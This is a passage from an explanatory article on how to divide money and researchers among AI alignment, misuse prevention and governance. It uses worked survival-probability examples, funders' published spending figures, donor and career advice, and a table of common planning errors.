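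On one view, takeover has a stand-alone probability of 60% and each of the other four routes has 5%. On the other view, all five routes have 20%. The chance of survival is almost the same, 32.6% on the first view and 32.8% on the second, so people who held these views would agree about how much danger there is.

In this example, alignment work reduces only the hazard from takeover, and misuse prevention only the hazard from attacks by outsiders. The first $100 million spent on either removes 30% of its route's hazard over the period. Governance work reduces the hazard from all five routes, and the first $100 million spent on it would cut each by 12.5% once the resulting measures are in force. In each field, every further $100 million achieves half as much as the previous $100 million.

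If takeover is the dominant route, closing it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48.9 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for closing any one of the other routes. If the routes are equally likely, closing any one of them lowers it by 8.2 points.

Timing matters most for governance in this example. If the hazards are constant and new laws and agreements take four of the twenty years to arrive, the first block removes 10% of each hazard over the period instead of 12.5%.

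Suppose each block of alignment work also makes AI more useful to would-be dictators, raising the hazard from seizures of power by a tenth. This cancels only about 2% of the first block's benefit if AI takeover accounts for most of the hazard, but a third of it if the routes are equally hazardous. The best plans are the same with or without this effect, so the figures below leave it out. The cost, $400 million, is far too little to make the world noticeably poorer.

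| Alignment | Misuse prevention | Governance | Survival if takeover dominates | Survival if the routes are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 32.6% | 32.8% |
| $400m | $0 | $0 | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| $300m | $0 | $100m | **59.0%** | 41.2% |
| $200m | $0 | $200m | 58.2% | 42.8% |
| $100m | $100m | $200m | 51.5% | **44.3%** |
| $0 | $0 | $400m | 40.2% | 40.4% |

If most of the risk comes from takeover, three quarters of the money should go to alignment. If the routes carry equal risk, half should go to governance and a quarter each to alignment and misuse prevention. In neither case should governance get all the money, even though it acts on every route, because later blocks of governance work achieve much less than the first.

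The best plan depends on takeover's share of the total hazard. Below one third, the $100m–$100m–$200m plan is best. Between one third and two thirds, it is best to split the money equally between alignment and governance, and above two thirds, it is best to give alignment $300 million. If hazards are proportional, Christiano's 48% falls in the middle range, while the forecasters who put takeover's share at four fifths would give alignment $300 million.

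These ranges assume that the other four routes are equally dangerous. In the middle range, misuse prevention should replace the second block of governance if attacks by outsiders make up more than a sixth of the total hazard.

A planner who can't decide between the two views can divide the money equally between alignment and governance. This split gives the highest average survival if the planner's confidence that takeover dominates is between about 18% and 69%. It is nearly the best plan if takeover does dominate, and falls only 1.5 points short of the best plan if the routes are equal.

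The best division also depends on how much each block of money would achieve. If takeover is the dominant risk but the first block of alignment work would remove less than about 12% of that risk, governance should get money first. Someone who shares MIRI's doubts about current alignment methods is roughly in this position. If the routes are equally hazardous and governance is only half as effective as assumed, the second block of governance money should go elsewhere. If governance does nothing about gradual loss of influence, as earlier evidence suggested, neither of the two best plans changes.

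### How the field divides its money and staff

Nobody publishes a reliable breakdown of spending on alignment, misuse prevention and governance. The closest is *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, in which Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gives the following figures for its own grants.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
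| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |

In 2025 the first category received more than five times as much funding as biosecurity, but the categories don't match the routes to catastrophe. The first category includes security work, which can keep a model out of a terrorist's hands, so some of that funding goes to misuse prevention. Some biosecurity spending would be worthwhile even without AI. There is no separate figure for governance.

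Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the expected giving of thirteen funders in 2026. These figures total about $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025, although the total counts money twice when one funder gives to another. Coefficient accounts for more than half. The OpenAI Foundation is next, with an estimated $250 million for work that includes defences against biological and cyber attacks, but by November it had not published a list of these grants.

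Several smaller funders lean towards governance. Astralis, which planned to raise about $100 million in 2026, supports international cooperation and governance in Asia and Europe. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, lists only one AI programme on its site, AI governance. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about $29.4 million of the fund's $34.2 million went to AI that year and $2.6 million to biosecurity, but does not separate technical work from governance.

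Staff numbers look much more balanced than funding. In 2025, organisations focused on AI safety employed roughly 600 full-time staff on technical work and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. These estimates miss many academics and Chinese groups, and the technical staff include people who work on misuse, for example by making models harder to manipulate. Technical research can cost more per person because it needs a lot of computing power.

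Manifund runs a grant database called Trace, but AI assigned most of its subject labels, and Manifund (2026) warns that they may be wrong. None of these sources covers what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and including that spending could greatly change the estimated split among alignment, misuse prevention and governance.

### What one donor or researcher can do

A donor who gives $10,000 can't noticeably change how a field that spends more than a billion dollars a year divides its money. She should therefore give it all to the kind of work where the next dollar does the most good, just as a small budget in the two-route example should all go to the first route. The ideal division for the world is useful to her mainly for seeing which work others have neglected. Ord advises individuals to help bring the world's spending closer to that ideal.

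Suppose the field has already spent its $400 million to suit the dominant view, with $300 million on alignment, nothing on misuse prevention and $100 million on governance. The table shows what another $100 million would gain. A small gift would gain roughly in proportion to its size.

| Next $100 million | Gain if takeover dominates | Gain if the routes are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 2.1 points | 0.3 points |
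| Misuse prevention | 0.9 points | 2.9 points |
| Governance | 3.4 points | 2.4 points |

A donor who is convinced that takeover is the main danger should still give to governance, because the field has already funded the best alignment work. A donor who thinks the routes are equally dangerous should give to misuse prevention. A donor who gives these two views equal credence should choose governance, which has an average gain of 2.9 points.

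Her gift may also change what other funders do. If she supports a project that Coefficient Giving would have funded, she frees Coefficient's money for something else. That may be worth little at the moment, because Coefficient reports that its work is limited mainly by staff time, not money. She can add more by finding a good project that large funders have no time to assess.

Small projects are a likely place to find good work that lacks funding. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a shortage of people and systems for assessing grants, especially for small projects. It also promotes a service meant to fix this, which was a reason to stress the problem, but the results of the service's first round support its account. Manifund reports that the round divided $1 million among 33 projects, although reviewers had endorsed 91 of the 581 applications. A donor who lacks the time or knowledge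 to judge such projects can give through a regrantor, who chooses grants on behalf of others.

Researchers also have to consider personal fit, because people are far less interchangeable than dollars. A researcher can compare fields by multiplying the gain from the next unit of work in each by how productive she would be there. In the last table, if takeover dominates, she should choose alignment over governance if she would be at least about 1.7 times as productive in it. If the routes are equal, she should choose alignment over misuse prevention only if she would be at least about eight times as productive in it. A talented interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside AI models, might well be eight times as good at that as at vaccine policy, but someone with general scientific training probably wouldn't be.

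Fit also matters within a field. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that reducing misuse of aligned AI requires work on robustness, good governance and *AI control*, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems whether or not they are aligned. An alignment researcher who worries about dictators misusing aligned AI could therefore move to robustness or control and still use most of her skills.

Coefficient Giving adds that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that many employees of AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. It is a funder that wants applicants, so it has an interest in encouraging these employees. But if it is right, another person who can lead a new organisation may matter more than another donor in any of the three fields.

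### Common errors

Most bad divisions of effort come from a few mistakes, and a planner can often spot them without redoing the arithmetic.

| Error | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Using first-cause figures as stand-alone probabilities | The listed risks add up exactly to the total risk, but the planner multiplies the chances of escaping them |
| Ranking work by the points it removes from its own risk | The ranking stays the same when the survival probabilities change |
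| Dividing money evenly out of habit | Each field gets about a third under very different estimates |
| Splitting one route into many | Alignment looks less useful after someone adds more takeover scenarios to the list |
| Comparing a finished treaty with a year of research | The estimate for the treaty includes no chance that governments reject it |
| Leaving out side effects | The risk of misuse is the same before and after a breakthrough in alignment, with no reason given |
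| Cutting work because its route looks safe | The low estimate assumes that the work continues |
| Judging proposals one at a time | Every proposal falls short by itself, and nobody has calculated what the whole set would achieve |
| Averaging over possible worlds too early | The planner is unsure how dangerous the world is, but uses a single probability for each route |
| Copying the ideal global shares in a small gift | A donor gives to all three fields although she thinks one of them is far more neglected |
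| Choosing work by its Shapley value | A donor turns down the project where her money would add most, because she would have to share the credit |
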